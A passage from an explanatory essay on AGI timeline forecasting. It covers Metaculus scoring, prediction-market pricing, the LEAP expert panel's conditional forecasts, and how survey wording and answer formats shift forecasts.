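Suppose that Clara enters her curve on an evenly spaced scale covering the 180 years from 2020 to the end of 2199, with only the upper bound open. She gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving between 2038 and 2048, or 1.25% a year, so her density there is 0.0125 × 180 = 2.25. Her scores for three outcomes would be:

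| Outcome | Clara's forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2043 | f = 2.25 | +43 |
| AGI arrives in 2150 | f = 0.13 | about −100 |
| No AGI by the end of 2199 | p = 18% | +64 |

The forecaster spread only 7% of her probability over the 22nd century, so she scores badly if AGI arrives in 2150. If AGI hasn't arrived by the upper bound, she gains 64 points, whether it arrives in 2201 or never. A forecaster who gave that outcome the crowd's 1.4% would lose about 64 points. Metaculus applies the 5% baseline to all such questions by convention, so it isn't an estimate of how likely AGI is to miss the upper bound.

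These scores are for a single moment, but a forecaster's final score is an average over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting zero for any time before the first forecast or after an early resolution. The general question is scheduled to stay open for 179 years. If Clara forecasts in October 2026 and AGI arrives in the middle of 2043, her 43 points count for less than 17 of those years, so her final score is about 4. If no AGI arrives by the end of 2199, she scores 64 points for the time after her forecast, and her final score is about 62.

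Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, since every moment has the same weight. But the rewards for being right about AGI in the next few decades are tiny, so a forecaster who mainly wants points would do better on a question that closes next month.

### Why early resolutions lean towards yes

Metaculus includes zeros for the time after an early resolution because a question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2100?" can resolve Yes early but not No. If it averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, people could exploit the scoring by forecasting close to 100% at first, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lowering their forecasts towards the end.

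Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a performance review this week. He thinks he has a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. If he passes, he still has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. His honest forecast is therefore 24% this week and 5% for the rest of the year. Without the zeros, he could expect 36 points from forecasting honestly, but 68 from forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards. This is because if he were fired this week, the question would end and only his 99% forecast would count. With the zeros, he could expect 56 points from forecasting honestly and 48 from exaggerating.

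This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't help someone who judges forecasters by the questions that have resolved so far. Suppose forecasters give 50% to each of 100 unrelated questions about whether AI will reach some milestone by 2100, and 50% is the true probability for each. By 2050, perhaps 25 of the milestones have been reached, so those questions have resolved Yes and the other 75 are still open. Judged only on resolved questions, the forecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI, because they gave 50% to 25 events that all happened. This is corrected only in 2100, when about half of the original questions resolve No on the same day.

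*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 date questions about AI, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than forecast, five of them before the community's 25th percentile. Because questions with distant dates can't have resolved late yet, this is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters expect AI progress to be too slow.

A better test includes the questions that are still open and compares how many have resolved with how many the community expected to resolve by now. The community gave four of the 41 questions a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by now, which implies that one or two of them would, and one did. Four questions are too few to establish that the forecasts were accurate, but this group doesn't show the apparent bias towards slow progress.

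The two AGI questions will produce lopsided evidence throughout the lifetimes of everyone now living. If a system passes the general test in 2031, the question will resolve and people who expected a long wait will score poorly. If those people are right, the question will stay open, and it cannot resolve in favour of someone who expected no AGI by the bound until the last week of 2199.

### Prediction markets and nearer dates

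In a prediction market, forecasters trade shares instead of being scored. In a simple version, a Yes share pays $1 if an event happens by the cut-off date and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. People usually read a Yes price of 40 cents as a 40% probability. Most AGI markets ask about a single date, often only a few years away.

Manifold has a series of such questions for successive years, running as far as "before 2048". One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, is open in 2026. The definition is looser than the four tests on Metaculus. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defines AGI as a system that can learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, and can in theory do any intellectual task a human can. It resolves Yes if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before the date. The series has no "after the upper bound" answer, so a No on its last question takes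 its place.

Real-money markets have offered even nearer dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Kalshi traders in January 2026 gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket had AGI by 2027 at 9%. The article doesn't give either market's rules, which limits what we can conclude from the prices. If the Kalshi question is only about OpenAI, its No answer also includes AGI that another company builds first.

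The Kalshi price is hard to reconcile with Metaculus because it gives one company a better chance than Metaculus gives all companies together. At about the same time, according to TechBullion, the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which implies a little over 30% by 2030. The Kalshi traders were probably betting on an easier test than the Metaculus one, which includes assembling a model car, though they may also have been more optimistic.

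Prices can also differ from probabilities because a bet ties up money until the market resolves. Suppose that traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and get no interest on their shares. Someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive within a year will pay at most 1/1.04, or about 96 cents, for a No share. She therefore has no reason to push the Yes price below about 4%, even though she thinks the probability is zero. For a market with n years left, the corresponding price is

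1 − 1/1.04ⁿ

Over four years, this comes to about 15%, so waiting costs alone can't explain Kalshi's 40%. Over 22 years, roughly the time from 2026 to the end of Manifold's series, it comes to about 58%. A trader who was sure AGI would not arrive before 2048 would have no financial reason to bet against it at any price below 58%.

Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 also has to wait for the payout, so in 2026 they would pay no more than about 47 cents for a Yes share. At any price between 47% and 58%, these two traders disagree completely, but neither wants to bet. A price in the middle of that range could last for years while giving little information about what either of them believes. Manifold's play money earns no bank interest, but its users face a similar choice, because currency tied up until 2048 can't be used on questions that resolve next month.

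The cost of waiting for a payout can even leave prices for different dates inconsistent with each other. The chance of AGI before 2036 can't be lower than the chance before 2035, but suppose the two markets stand at 38% and 40%. A trader can buy Yes for 2036 at 38 cents and No for 2035 at 60 cents. At least one share will pay $1, and both will if AGI arrives during 2035, so she is guaranteed a profit of at least 2 cents on 98. Over most of a decade, that is a worse return than almost any savings account, so she may reasonably skip the trade and leave the prices uncorrected.

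This can't happen within one Metaculus forecast, because a date question has a single curve that never falls. A user who asked Manifold to add date questions also wanted one distribution over all dates instead of a separate bet for each, but thought Metaculus's format didn't translate well to prediction markets.

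## Asking first whether AGI arrives before 2100, then when

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and then the years in which they would expect it if it does. This is a smaller task than on Metaculus, where forecasters have to draw a curve that covers almost two centuries.

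The panel answered these questions in Wave 8 of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute launched the panel in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part in Wave 8, because 264 completed both that wave and the first.

### The panel's test for AGI

LEAP panelists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour.

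If an accountant costs $60 an hour, a system that does the same work could cost up to $300. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025, so people who later get better at their jobs don't make the test harder. But because of the word "every", a system that surpassed accountants, lawyers and programmers but not psychotherapists would fail.

A footnote in the institute's post defines the term differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the top human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no cost limit, doesn't require success in every occupation and leaves out the panel's vote. The post presents its results under the longer definition, so they are best read as forecasts about that definition.

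### From conditional to unconditional dates

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree before 2100. (In 2022, with Bostrom as the judge, the tournament's medians were 74.8% for superforecasters and 85% for experts.) If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

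To remove the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, multiply each conditional probability by the probability that the assumption is true:

P(T ≤ t) = P(T < 2100) × P(T ≤ t, given T < 2100)

For the experts, this gives:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
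| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

The experts' answers therefore give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 20% chance of arriving in each of three later periods: 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, and 2065 to 2100. The remaining 20% is the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. That happens when the conditional probability reaches

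0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

which is halfway between 50% and 75%. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts it in 2057 or 2058. The experts' curve seems to flatten as it goes on, because it takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%. A smooth curve would probably cross a little before the halfway point, so 2057 is the better guess.

The same method moves the lower quartile from 2039 to about 2042 and the upper quartile from 2065 to about 2091. The upper quartile figure is weak because it depends on a straight line from 2065 to 2100, and the institute's post gives no date in between.

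The post gives only the median year for superforecasters, which puts their unconditional probability at 40% by 2047 and their unconditional median later than that. If their curve had the same shape as the experts' but ran three years earlier, it would reach 50% in about 2054.

### What happens when the condition disappears

The heading above these results in the institute's post refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That forecast assumes AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that appears only in the text below the heading. Without that condition, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, reaching 50% only about seven years later.

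In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment also objects that the institute's post on Wave 5 was a short summary that lost the nuance of the full report. Wave 5 included a question about when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark, and Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Seven years may not seem like much. The gap is small because the experts are fairly confident that AGI will arrive before 2100, and for people with more doubts it can be enormous. Suppose that three forecasters each think AGI has a constant chance of arriving in any given year from 2026 onwards, as long as it hasn't arrived already:

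| Chance each year | Chance before 2100 | Conditional median | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 2045 | 2049 |
| 1% | 52% | 2056 | 2095 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 2062 | 2719 |

Their unconditional medians are 670 years apart, but their conditional medians differ by only 17 years. The forecaster in the bottom row thinks AGI will almost certainly not arrive this century, yet she can truthfully report a conditional median of 2062.

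The conditional median is the date by which a forecaster's cumulative probability of AGI reaches half its 2100 value, so it cannot fall after 2100, whatever she believes. A panel could become far more sceptical about AGI while its conditional median hardly changed, so the date means little without the panel's probability that AGI arrives before 2100.

### Multiplying the medians of a group

The 40% for 2050 would be exact if one expert had given both the 80% and the 2050. But as with the tournament's medians, different people may be in the middle for each figure. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

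| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Emil | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Farah | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the group's medians gives 80% × 50% = 40%, but the median of the three experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 30%. This is because Dana is confident that AGI will arrive before 2100 but expects a long wait, while Farah has doubts about whether it will arrive this century. The average of the three probabilities is about 41%. If the experts who were more confident about 2100 also expected AGI earlier, the same person would be in the middle of every column, and the product of the medians would exactly equal the median for 2050.

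With each panelist's answers, an analyst could do the multiplication person by person and then take the median for every year. The analyst could also check whether people who doubt that AGI will arrive before 2100 tend to give late dates, and could weight the conditional dates differently. In a simple median, somebody who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 has as much influence on the year as somebody who gives it 99%.

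Individual data would also help in interpreting the range from 2039 to 2065. These years seem to be the experts' median answers for the 25% and 75% points. If so, the range describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's 2025 forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement. If the AGI question had the same split, averaging everyone's curves into one would double the variance and make the range about 1.4 times as wide, increasing it from 26 years to roughly 37. This estimate is rough because the split comes from other questions and the calculation assumes that averaging doesn't change the shape of the curve.

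### Letting the panel decide

The tournament made its result depend on one person's standards and lifespan, Bostrom's. The institute avoids this by relying on a majority of panelists, but somebody has to keep the panel going. The institute planned monthly surveys through 2028, and its post doesn't explain who would count as a panelist in 2050 or 2090. Future panelists would also need to know how well professionals did their jobs in 2025, which may be hard to establish decades later.

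Asking people to predict a panel's opinion creates another problem, which caused a dispute over one of LEAP's first questions. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute then asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

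In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake, which concerns the difference between a share of people and a probability. For example, someone who expects 60% of a town to vote for a new bridge may be 95% sure that the vote will pass.

Even the probability that the panel chooses "rapid" can differ from the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

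0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Predicting the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" takes another calculation, and the best answer depends on the scoring rule. In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute scores the squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. If it scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. A panelist who expected the same shares and answered 23% under the squared-error rule would believe that rapid progress was only about 5% likely.

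Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly to describe the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Titotal concludes that nobody can know which question the respondents thought they were answering.

After the criticism, the institute corrected its white paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking what the panel will choose on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would have no objective answer to score. Karger added that even a stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict what the other panelists will choose.

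Titotal accepts the need for some scorable questions, but doubts that a single question can separate a panelist's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. One panelist may give a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" because he thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another may give the same answer because he thinks the panel will choose at random. Titotal would first ask directly about progress, then about how the panel would vote.

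Karger also objected that the mistake did not greatly affect the white paper's results, which included five main findings supported by several pieces of evidence. Titotal considers this fair but notes that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, so readers were likely to single this one out.

### Does the 2026 question avoid the fault?

The AGI question in Wave 8 asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so its 80% is a probability and can't be confused with a share. The panel agreeing that AGI has arrived is still different from AGI arriving.

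Let q be a panelist's probability that AGI, as defined, will exist before 2100. If she borrows the error rates from titotal's example, she expects the panel to agree with 90% probability if AGI exists and with 20% probability if it doesn't. Her answer to the survey is then

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

This equals 80% when q is about 86%. Her survey answer leaves 20% beyond 2100, but she sees only a 14% chance that AGI will not exist before then. If she is instead certain that the panel would recognise AGI, and still sees a 20% risk of a false alarm, q is 75% and the chance that AGI will not exist before 2100 is 25%.

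These error rates are invented, and a panel that meets repeatedly until 2100 would have many chances both to recognise a real AGI and to declare one too early. Relying on a panel also affects the dates. If panelists usually need five years to agree that a system qualifies, a forecast that they will agree in 2050 implies that the system arrives in 2045.

The institute could measure the gap by also asking separately whether AGI will exist before 2100 and whether the panel would agree if it did. Some of the experts' 20% may reflect doubts about the panel rather than about AI, and readers can't tell from the published answer alone.

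### After Wave 8

The panel's next survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contain no new AGI dates, so the Wave 8 figures are the latest AGI forecasts in the panel's published highlights through Wave 9. The institute announced that the following wave would be about the benefits of AI.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too low. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026),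 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that other forecasts were also too low. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

In response to such results, panelists might bring their AGI dates forward but keep their probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The two-part format would show this as an earlier conditional median. It would also show the opposite case, where someone becomes more confident that AGI will arrive before 2100 but doesn't expect it any sooner if it does.

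Wave 9 used the same format for a different event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. If it does happen, both groups put even odds on it happening by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. The experts' overall probability reaches 50% only when their conditional probability reaches about 81% (0.5 / 0.62), well after 2035.

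## How the dates and the answer format change the forecast

The calculations so far are based on a fixed probability curve for each forecaster, with each format showing a different part of it, but real answers are less stable. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants about AGI again in different words, and they gave a lower probability for a later date than they had given for an earlier one.

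### The survey after the tournament

Participants filled in this survey between November 2022 and February 2023. One question asked for the probability of AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. Hadshar compares the answers with the tournament forecasts of people who took part in both:

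| Group | Tournament: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Tournament: by 2100 | Survey: AGI by 2070 | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% | 74.9% | 13% | 78 |
| All experts | 45.5% | 86% | 25% | 59 |
| AI experts | 46% | 87% | 20% | 23 |

If both questions were about the same event, the probability for 2070 could not be lower than the one for 2050. A straight line between the superforecasters' two tournament medians gives about 43% for 2070, more than three times their survey answer. Their median forecast for "advanced AI" had given even odds of it arriving by 2060.

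News about AI is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT came out early in the survey period and, if anything, should have raised the forecasts.

Some of the drop could be because different people answered the two questions. The 13% is the median of 78 superforecasters, of whom at most 31 had answered the Bostrom question. About 20 of the 78 gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more. Those 20 could include most of the people with high tournament forecasts. If so, few people changed their minds, and those who had skipped the Bostrom question were much more sceptical. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether this happened, but the published medians don't allow that. The comparison is even weaker for AI experts, since only five of the 23 had answered both questions.

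The tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, while the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Both groups' forecasts fell in the survey, but if the tournament's reward had pulled superforecasters up and experts down towards each other, the experts' forecasts should have risen without it. People may have taken less care without a reward, though carelessness alone doesn't explain why both groups moved in the same direction. The survey also had no team discussion, but this probably made little difference, because four months of discussion had changed few minds in the tournament.

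The definition of AGI is a more likely explanation. Bostrom might say AGI has arrived as soon as a laboratory demonstrates it, whereas a full substitute for human labour would presumably also have to do physical work cheaply.

A much larger survey suggests how far such wording can move a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed them in 2023. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which requires the same of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should arrive at about the same time, but the combined forecasts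 reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the answers before any statistical processing. The median researcher gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years. That is close to the superforecasters' 13% for AI that can replace human labour by 2070, about 48 years away at the time. For high-level machine intelligence, the median researcher gave a 50% chance within 40 years. A question about labour can therefore produce a very low forecast even from people who are optimistic about AI when the question is worded differently.

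The two AI Impacts questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of four specific jobs, including surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through examples may have changed people's expectations, or that some respondents may have had physical work or actual adoption in mind, although the instructions asked only about feasibility. They don't know which explanation is right.

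AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the 50% dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates had moved earlier, but the gap between them was still 56 years.

Another inconsistency appears within the unpaid post-tournament survey itself, so neither rewards nor teamwork can explain it. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years". Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The second question covered two more years, to the end of 2072, too few to explain gaps of 12 and 25 percentage points. Some people presumably agreed with the statement while thinking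 it less likely than not. An agreement scale has no fixed probability at which "neutral" becomes "agree", so a forecaster who puts the probability at 40% can reasonably tick either.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts has also tested the effect of the answer format directly, by randomly assigning researchers to one of two formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within a set number of years ("fixed-years"). The other half gave the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely ("fixed-probabilities"). If people already had a probability curve in mind and read their answers off it, both formats would produce the same curve.

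They produced very different ones. In 2023, high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away at 50% probability for the fixed-years group and 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group. The fixed-years format had produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 too. Adamczewski's figures show the effect in the median answers themselves:

| Fixed years: probability given | Fixed probabilities: years given |
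|---|---|
| within 10 years: 10% | 10% likely: 5 years |
| within 20 years: 30% | 50% likely: 20 years |
| within 40 years: 50% | 90% likely: 50 years |

At 20 years, one group's median is 30% and the other's is 50%. The difference is even larger for the remaining probability. The median answer in the fixed-years group leaves 50% beyond the next 40 years, while the median answer in the other group leaves 10% beyond the next 50. The two would be consistent only if 40 percentage points fell between years 40 and 50.

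The effect also appears for an ordinary job. Among researchers who gave years, about 85% gave answers implying at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Only about half of those who gave probabilities put the chance that high.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines the answers of two groups whose dates were 17 years apart. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 289 researchers that used the same two formats and produced a combined 50% date of 2060.

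Some people cannot answer truthfully in the fixed-probabilities format. A researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI will never arrive has no year by which she considers it 90% likely. If she has to type a number, she may choose an enormous one. Some respondents did, for whatever reason, and the average answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years for high-level machine intelligence and about a million years for full automation of labour. Such answers barely affect the medians, and we cannot tell from either the averages or the medians how many people meant "never".

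AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averages the curves. A gamma distribution's cumulative probability always approaches 100%, so the fitted curve leaves no probability that the event never happens, even if the respondent did. It can represent such doubts only as a very long wait. For full automation of labour, Adamczewski finds that the averaged curve reaches 80% in 2843. He prefers to combine tasks with occupations and take the median of the individual curves, which brings the 80% point to 2103, though he has very little confidence that the median is better than the average.

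The tournament's two AGI questions differed in the same way. The Bostrom question gave years and asked for probabilities, while the "advanced AI" question gave probabilities and asked for years. The 17-year gap between superforecasters' answers may come partly from this difference in format, and not only from advanced AI being easier to achieve, since AI Impacts found a gap of the same size with the definition unchanged. The format may also explain some of the extra probability that superforecasters left after 2100 on the Bostrom question.

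### What a list leaves out

Psychologists have studied related effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about everyday events. The examples with Clara below illustrate predictions about AGI questions based on those findings, not measurements of how AGI forecasters behave.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students and car mechanics why a car might fail to start. A fault tree sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. Their trees had four to eight branches, including "all other problems". In one comparison, a group of mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition and vandalism. They imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same tree with three branches missing.

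The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems". For example, if the first group assigned 30 cases to the three missing branches and 8 to "all other problems", the second group should have assigned about 38 to "all other problems". In the experiment, that number rose by much less than it should have. Students and mechanics were both insensitive to the omissions, so practical knowledge of cars didn't remove the effect.

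Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of causes that aren't listed (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important (credibility). To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and had participants generate causes themselves.

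"After 2100 or never" is a catch-all of the same kind. It covers slow progress, a long ban, an unsolved scientific problem and many other possibilities without naming any of them. Going by the fault-tree result, forecasters will give it too little probability. Credibility could lower that probability further, because forecasters may take a scale that stops in 2100 as a sign that its author expects AGI by then. The tournament's participants wrote rationales for both higher and lower forecasts, which may have reduced the effect by making them think of reasons for delay.

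### Drifting towards equal shares

The number of possible answers also affects people's forecasts. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, find that judged probabilities are biased towards equal shares for all categories. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This would make their forecasts depend on how a question writer divides the same possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence.

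A simple model combines the forecaster's belief with the equal share. If an event covers k of the n categories, and d is the strength of the drift, then

stated probability = (1 − d) × belief + d × k/n

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a linear model of this kind to study how to reduce the bias for continuous quantities, which include dates.

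Clara, the invented forecaster, leaves 25% after 2100. If d is 0.2, an arbitrary choice, the model predicts these answers:

| Answers offered | Equal share beyond 2100 | Clara's stated probability beyond 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100; after 2100 or never | 1 in 2 | 30% |
| By 2100; after 2100; never | 2 in 3 | 33% |
| Eight periods up to 2100; after 2100 or never | 1 in 9 | 22% |

Splitting late arrival from never raises their total, and splitting the years before 2100 lowers it, though Clara's beliefs are the same throughout.

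The tournament data only weakly support the idea that forecasters give each period an equal share of the probability. The three dates divide the future into four parts: up to 2030, 2030 to 2050, 2050 to 2100, and after 2100 or never. Equal shares would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 74.8%, very close to 75%, but this is probably a coincidence, because their medians for 2030 and 2050 were 1% and 20.5%. Equal shares can't explain the low figure in the post-tournament survey either, because a single date divides the future into two parts, and equal shares would then pull the forecast up towards 50%.

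*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated and extended a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich. It found support for partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than expected, which leaves some doubt about how general it is.

### Describing a possibility

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

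P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. Spelling out what a description contains, which they call unpacking, tends to increase its support. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

Participants may take the list as a hint that a cause it mentions, such as heart disease, is common, but this doesn't fully explain the effect. Tversky and Koehler had each participant take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children, so that nobody would think the researchers had chosen the digit because it was a likely answer. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

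Suppose that, for Clara, AGI "by 2100" has a support of 3 and "not by 2100" has a support of 1. She gives AGI by 2100 a probability of 3/4, or 75%. If the question writer describes several ways AGI might be delayed or prevented, and the support for "not by 2100" rises to 1.5, her answer falls to 3/4.5, or 67%. A vivid description of how AI could advance would raise her answer. Tversky and Koehler's results also suggest that if separate groups estimated "by 2100", "after 2100" and "never", the three answers would add up to more than 100%. An analyst then couldn't find the probability of "never" by subtracting the other two from 100%.

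Something close to a test of this appears in the post-tournament survey. The institute asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. It also asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. Growth by 2070 is also growth by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. The medians were:

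| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

The AI experts gave the event three times the probability when the question named AI and allowed 30 fewer years. If every respondent had been consistent, no group's median could have been lower in the second column than in the first. Naming a route to explosive growth may have made that growth easier to imagine, as support theory predicts. But the institute didn't design the two questions as an experiment, and some respondents may have responded to the words "transformative AI" and overlooked the definition.

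Small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included example odds for rare events. A forecaster who thinks it very unlikely that AGI will never arrive might likewise write 1% on a percentage scale and 1 in 10,000 when asked for odds.

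### A scale that ends in 2050 or in 2200

All three effects should make early AGI seem more likely on a shorter scale. A scale ending in 2050 groups all years from 2051 onwards into one catch-all answer, while extending it to 2200 shows the forecaster another 150 years as separate dates.

The equal-shares model gives a sense of the possible size. Clara believes that AGI is 40% likely by 2050. Suppose one questionnaire offers her five five-year periods from 2026 to 2050 and a single answer for everything later. Another offers seven 25-year periods from 2026 to 2200 and an answer for the rest. With d at 0.2, she would state:

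- Scale ending in 2050: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5/6 = 48.7%
- Scale ending in 2200: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 1/8 = 34.5%

The effects push the forecast in opposite directions when a plain question has two answers, "by 2100" and "after 2100 or never". The catch-all and unpacking effects would lead Clara to give the second answer less than the 25% she would settle on after considering every possibility. Equal shares would lead her to give it more, because an equal share is 50%. An experiment could compare the effects by randomly giving forecasters either one leftover answer or several described ones, then checking whether the total probability on the leftover answers differs.

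Typical answers can stay close to the present even when the scale is long. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s by Müller and Bostrom, respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, but the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, all within the first 3% of the scale. Respondents chose a year for each probability rather than dividing probability among periods, so the result is only indirect evidence against the equal-shares prediction.

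Müller and Bostrom also let respondents tick "never" for each of the three probabilities. The researcher who sees a 15% chance that AGI never arrives can therefore answer truthfully at the 90% point, where AI Impacts' format would have required her to give a year. Ticking "never" there means that she puts at least 10% on AGI never arriving, assuming, as the question told her to, that science continues without major disruption.

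## Why the forecasts alone cannot separate late arrival from never

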